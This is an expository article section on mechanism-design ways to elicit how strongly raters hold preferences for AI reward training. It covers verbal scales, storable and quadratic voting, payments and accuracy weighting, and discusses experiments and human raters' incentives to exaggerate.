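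No direct reply to Whitfill and Slocum appears to have been published, but other work suggests that comparisons may be more useful than their theorem seems to imply. Halpern and colleagues agree that comparisons can't identify the best response exactly, but point out that a system trained on them may still come close. Researchers call the possible shortfall "distortion" and study how large it can get. A little information about how strong people's preferences are can reduce it. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) cites results showing this for elections with one winner, and proposes asking only whether a preference is strong or weak, which people find easier than giving a number.

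The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer could ask a rater whether she cares more about getting the correct dose or the charming poem. Her answer would still be a choice rather than a number, but it would distinguish the health app from the greeting-card app. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains on such questions. When a rater ranks one preference as stronger than another, the loss uses the score gap of the weaker one as the margin for the stronger one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine the relative sizes of all a person's preferences. A rater could still lie about which issue matters most to her, but she could raise one issue only by ranking it above others she may also care about.

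## Ways to collect intensity without rewarding exaggeration

A rater can exaggerate a numeric score because she gives up no more by reporting a 10 than a 7. Medians, including the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, reduce the reward for exaggerating but discard information about intensity that the developer may want. Other designs keep that information but give strong reports a downside. A rater who makes one might feel guilty about exaggerating, lose influence over other questions, pay money, or have less influence in the future.

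### Labels that make a top score harder to give

Many people dislike lying, but a vague scale lets them exaggerate without feeling they have lied. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested whether precise labels help in an online labour market where clients rate freelancers after each job. The average public rating there had risen from below 4 stars to about 4.8 over nine years.

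For 90 days in 2018, the platform added a question to its feedback form and randomly gave each client one of six versions. More than 66,000 clients submitted feedback. All versions had six possible answers, scored from 0 to 5 in the table.

| Question | Range of answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0 to 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating | "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Compared with others you have hired | "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
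| The same, with a note that the answer won't affect the freelancer's score | The same | 3.78 |
| Compared with others you have hired | The same, in random order | 3.46 |
| Compared with your expectations | "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were a 5, while the top answer made up at most 35.8% of ratings on any verbal scale. The first two versions asked the same question, so the labels must have caused the difference between them. Each verbal scale had three positive answers, so clients could praise a freelancer without choosing the highest one.

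The verbal answers also predicted rehiring better. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired went on to rehire that person at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a numeric 5.

Garg and Johari explain this by proposing that people feel worse about giving a false rating the more dishonest it seems to them. A client can give mediocre work a 5 without feeling dishonest, because 5 has come to mean "acceptable". She would find it harder to call the freelancer the best she has ever hired. Much of the inflation therefore probably came from how clients habitually used the scale. Telling clients that their answers wouldn't affect the freelancer's score made almost no difference, which fits this explanation, though clients may already have guessed that the question was a test.

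A little algebra shows why labels would work better on mild exaggerators than on determined ones. Suppose a developer averages n scores, and a rater gains v for every point by which the mean moves her way. Overstating by x points gains her vx/n. If her discomfort at lying is kx², she does best by overstating by

x = v / (2nk).

With five raters, v = 10 and k = 0.5, she exaggerates by two points. If clearer labels double k, she exaggerates by one. But even with those labels, a rater who cares ten times as much about the result would exaggerate by ten points, and one who doesn't mind lying at all would give the most extreme score. Garg and Johari likewise say that verbal scales can't stop fraud, such as sellers who fake transactions and rate themselves.

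The effect might also fade. Average ratings didn't rise during the 90 days, but ratings from the most active clients did, by an estimated one point after 100 ratings. A paid rater could complete 100 ratings within days. The platform wasn't yet using the answers to rank freelancers, so freelancers had no reason to press clients for better ones.

AI developers already use verbal labels in graded comparisons, but "much better" is nearly as vague as a score of 5. They could define it more concretely, for example as "the other response would make me stop using this system". Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces exaggeration in AI training data. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) comes closest. It reports that rewording the question alone changed people's choices and improved the reward function learned from them, although the effect varied with the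 task. However, its experiments tried to make people's answers fit the formula used in training, and gave participants no reason to exaggerate.

### Votes that run out

A budget makes raters give up influence on one question to gain it on another. In a system called storable votes, each person gets one regular vote per question and a few bonus votes to use on any question.

Suppose two raters disagree about whether a wedding toast should include a joke and whether it should be formal. Each has two bonus votes, and a coin flip settles ties. Rater 1 values getting her way at 20 points on the joke and 80 on formality. The table shows how many points she can expect.

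| Rater 2's bonus votes on the joke | Rater 1 puts both of hers on formality | Rater 1 puts both of hers on the joke |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 |

If she pretends to care most about the joke, she loses at least 30 points whatever rater 2 does. Splitting her bonus votes also never gives her a better result than putting both on formality.

Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tested storable votes with 182 students in groups of two, three or six. The computer gave each student a private value for each proposal, which she earned if the vote went her way. Proposals came one at a time, so students had to decide how many votes to save before they knew their value for the next proposal.

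The best strategy was difficult to work out, and few students found it. But nearly all of them cast more votes when they had more at stake, with occasional mistakes. That was enough to produce almost exactly the group results that the theory predicted.

Casella and colleagues scored those results on a scale where 0 means settling every disagreement at random and 100 means always choosing the side with more at stake. Compared with one vote per proposal, storable votes raised the score by 38 points for pairs and 4 points for groups of six, but lowered it by 3 points for groups of three. Pairs gained the most because a plain vote between two people who disagree always ends in a tie. In a group of three, a student who had saved her votes could override the other two on the last proposal even if she cared less about it than they did.

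Larger groups also give people a way to exaggerate. Suppose five raters each have one vote per question and one bonus vote. Three of them mildly want the joke and strongly want a short toast, while the other two strongly oppose the joke and mildly want a long toast. If each rater puts her bonus vote on the question she cares about most, the joke loses by four votes to three and the short toast wins by six to two. But if two of the three move their bonus votes to the joke, it wins by five to four, and the short toast still wins by four to two. Those two raters overstate how much they care about the joke and lose nothing, because the short toast wins without their bonus votes.

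People may not do this often. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, gave about 300 Californians one bonus vote to use on any of four propositions that might appear on the state ballot. For each proposition that passed, the researchers promised $250 to an organization supporting it. They estimate that 63% of people followed the rule of using the bonus vote on the proposition they cared about most, while only 4% followed the rule of using it on the closest contest. Most of the rest seemed to choose at random. But the respondents had no polls showing which contest was close, and in a real election campaigners would make sure voters knew.

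### Why the price of a vote should rise

In a large group, someone with several bonus votes usually does best by spending them all on one question, which hides how much she cares about the others. Quadratic voting discourages this because each extra vote on a question requires more credits than the one before. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and k votes take k².

Suppose a rater has 100 credits to spend on two questions, and the first matters to her more than the second, in the ratio 4 to 3. If each vote has the same small chance of changing either result, her benefit is proportional to 4 times her votes on the first question plus 3 times her votes on the second. She does best by casting eight votes on the first and six on the second, which cost 64 + 36 = 100 credits and give a total of 50. Spending all her credits on the first question would give her ten votes and a total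 of only 40. Because her best votes are in the same proportion as her preferences, the developer can read the relative strength of those preferences from her ballot.

The arithmetic is the same as when a developer divides each rater's scores by their standard deviation, but here raters can see the limit and plan around it. The method also has the same weakness, because a rater who knows that only one contest is close should put all her credits there. The votes also can't show how much she cares overall, because someone who values the questions at 40 and 30 would also cast eight votes and six.

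Casella and Sanchez gave another 300 or so Californians a simplified version of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four ordinary votes or fewer, heavier ones. About 40% chose a single vote with twice the normal weight. Majority voting, storable votes and quadratic voting all produced the same four results in the actual samples, so the researchers redrew each sample 10,000 times to simulate more elections and compared the results with how much people said they cared. After adjusting for a chance difference between the two samples, they found that storable votes captured 91% of the possible benefit, compared with 84% for majority voting. In the other sample, quadratic voting captured 98% and majority voting 91%. Total benefit fell in about one in five of the simulations in which a minority won at least one proposition. Before the adjustment, neither system's average gain over majority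 voting was statistically significant.

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) compares quadratic voting with ordinary survey scales more directly. In the study, 3,551 Americans gave their views on ten political issues. One group said how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy, another also said how important each issue was to them, and a third used quadratic voting, dividing 100 credits among the ten issues. All three groups could then act on their opinions, for example by donating part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control.

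Quadratic votes predicted donations significantly better than the ordinary scale did, and they also did better on follow-up tasks four months later, which included writing to senators. Adding the question about importance helped less consistently. On the ordinary scale, most people said they strongly supported gun control, whether or not they would donate to the cause. Quadratic voting gave them a limited budget of credits, and those who cared less tended to spend theirs on other issues. The Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) reports a similar advantage in predicting how people would donate a $35 prize, though small credit budgets worked less well than medium and large ones.

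The method takes more effort. Respondents had to watch a 90-second explanation, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that a tight budget may force people into arbitrary cuts. Some respondents may have overstated their views out of party loyalty, but none could gain by moving an average, because the survey didn't feed into a group decision. It is good evidence that budgets improve the measurement of honest preferences, but the evidence that they restrain strategic raters is mostly theoretical.

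No published work appears to have trained a reward model on budgeted votes. *Adaptive Margin RLHF*, which uses rankings of preferences by strength, comes closest. Budgets are hard to apply partly because raters usually see different prompts. A rater with ten trivial prompts could spend all her credits on them, while one with ten divisive prompts would have few credits for each. Budgets would suit a public consultation better, because everyone could vote on the same list of questions.

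### Charging raters for their effect on others

Economists have a more general solution, in which each person pays for the losses her report causes everyone else. Suppose four raters would each gain $1 from response B, and a fifth would gain $2 from response A. The developer adds up the reported amounts and chooses the response with the higher total. If the fifth rater is honest, B wins and she pays nothing. If she claims A is worth $6 to her, A wins and the other four lose a total of $4, so she pays $4 for something worth $2. If A really is worth $6 to her, she can report that, pay the $4 and still gain $2.

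Her payment depends on whether her report changes the result, not on how large a number she gives. In general, her net benefit is

V(result) + O(result) − O(without her),

where V is what a result is really worth to her and O is what it is worth to the others according to their reports. She can't affect the last term, so she wants the result that maximizes V + O. The developer chooses the result that maximizes her reported value plus O. If she reports V truthfully, the developer maximizes exactly what she wants, so no lie can do better.

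*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to organizations that share the cost of training one language model, such as several hospitals in the same city. Each organization submits a reward model that describes its preferences and reports how many members it has. The developer trains the language model to maximize the organizations' total benefit, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

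Without payments, a group can almost always gain by making its preferences look more polarized, even though Sun and colleagues limit how large the reported scores can be. In one version, each group's scores must add up to 1, but a group can still lower its score for the response it likes least and raise the one for its favourite. Charging each group for its effect on the others makes truthful reporting its best strategy. If small errors of up to ε distort the reported scores, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying.

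They tested the scheme on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In one test, a group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with a group that wanted funny ones. Until the researchers introduced the charges, a group benefited from exaggerating either its size or its differences from the other group. The researchers simulated the groups, using existing reward models to represent their preferences, so no human had to decide whether to lie.

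Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to work out what the model would have been like without each group. With ten groups, that means ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early or using checkpoints saved during the main run. Early stopping keeps the guarantee of honesty but may leave the developer owing a group money. Using checkpoints avoids that problem but weakens the guarantee.

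The scheme would be nearly unworkable with ordinary raters. A developer would need a separate calculation for each of thousands of people, and would have to charge workers it is supposed to pay. In a public consultation, rich participants could afford more influence than poor ones. Raters could also collude. Suppose two people would each gain $1 from A, while four would each gain $1 from B. If both of A's supporters claim $10, A wins by $20 to $4. A would have won with only one of those claims, so neither supporter changed the result individually and neither pays anything.

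Collecting real payments seems more practical with a few organizations that have contracts and accountants than with individual raters like Whitfill and Slocum's, whose payments were only hypothetical.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

A developer can also make exaggeration costly by reducing a rater's future influence when her reports turn out to be wrong. In the scheme that Hao and Duan (2024) propose in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, raters state the probability that one response is better than another. The developer combines their answers, trains the system and observes which response customers actually prefer. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

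1 − α × (average squared error),

where the error is the difference between her stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The constant α sets how quickly inaccurate raters lose weight.

Under squared error, raters do best by stating exactly what they believe. If a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer A, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula for α gives about 0.12. At that value, a rater who faced the same uncertainty in every round and always reported 1 could expect to finish with about a third of the weight she would have had by reporting 0.7.

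Hao and Duan prove that the system's average error approaches that of the best single rater as the number of rounds grows. In their simulations, this happened under their scheme but not under a plain mean or median. They also argue that the median encourages lying. This seems to contradict Moulin's theorem, but they assume that raters want their own report to be chosen as the median, whatever the number is, while Moulin assumes that raters want the result to be close to their ideal.

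The proof of honesty also relies on the unusual assumption that raters care only about how much weight they have over time, not about what they can do with it. A real rater could answer honestly for 99 rounds and then exaggerate in the last one, when she has no future influence to lose. She could also build up weight on easy questions and use it on the one she cares about.

The scheme needs a correct answer to check each report against, so it suits judgments about whether code runs or a summary is accurate. On contested values, customers' choices can show only what most of them prefer. If 60% of wedding guests would enjoy a joke about religion, the best report is 0.6, even from a rater who finds the joke deeply offensive. She would lose influence by reporting her own view, and if she predicts the majority's instead, the developer won't learn how strongly she objects.

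Hao and Duan used a real dataset of posts to summarize but generated the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) estimates users' reliability without a correct answer for each item. Users see one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, someone who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random. Cai and Li filtered preference data this way before training language models on it, and report better results. The filter would catch careless users, but it would miss a user who exaggerated on a few issues and otherwise chose sensibly. It might also exclude people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

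When raters share a goal, the developer may not need to check their accuracy. In *Weighting Votes, Rule Complexity and Information Aggregation*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2023) had 408 students guess the colour of a hidden triangle in groups of five or nine. Each student received a hint, knew how reliable it was, and could give their vote any weight from 0 to 20. In theory, someone whose hint is right 95% of the time should use about seven times the weight of someone whose hint is right 60% of the time. All members of a group earned the same amount, so claiming too much confidence could only hurt them. In most versions of the experiment, the groups did better than with majority voting, but not as well as they could have.

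A developer could therefore ask raters who are checking facts how confident they are, and give more weight to the confident ones. Raters judging the joke in the wedding toast would not share a goal, so if they were asked the same question, anyone who wanted their preference to win could claim to be certain.
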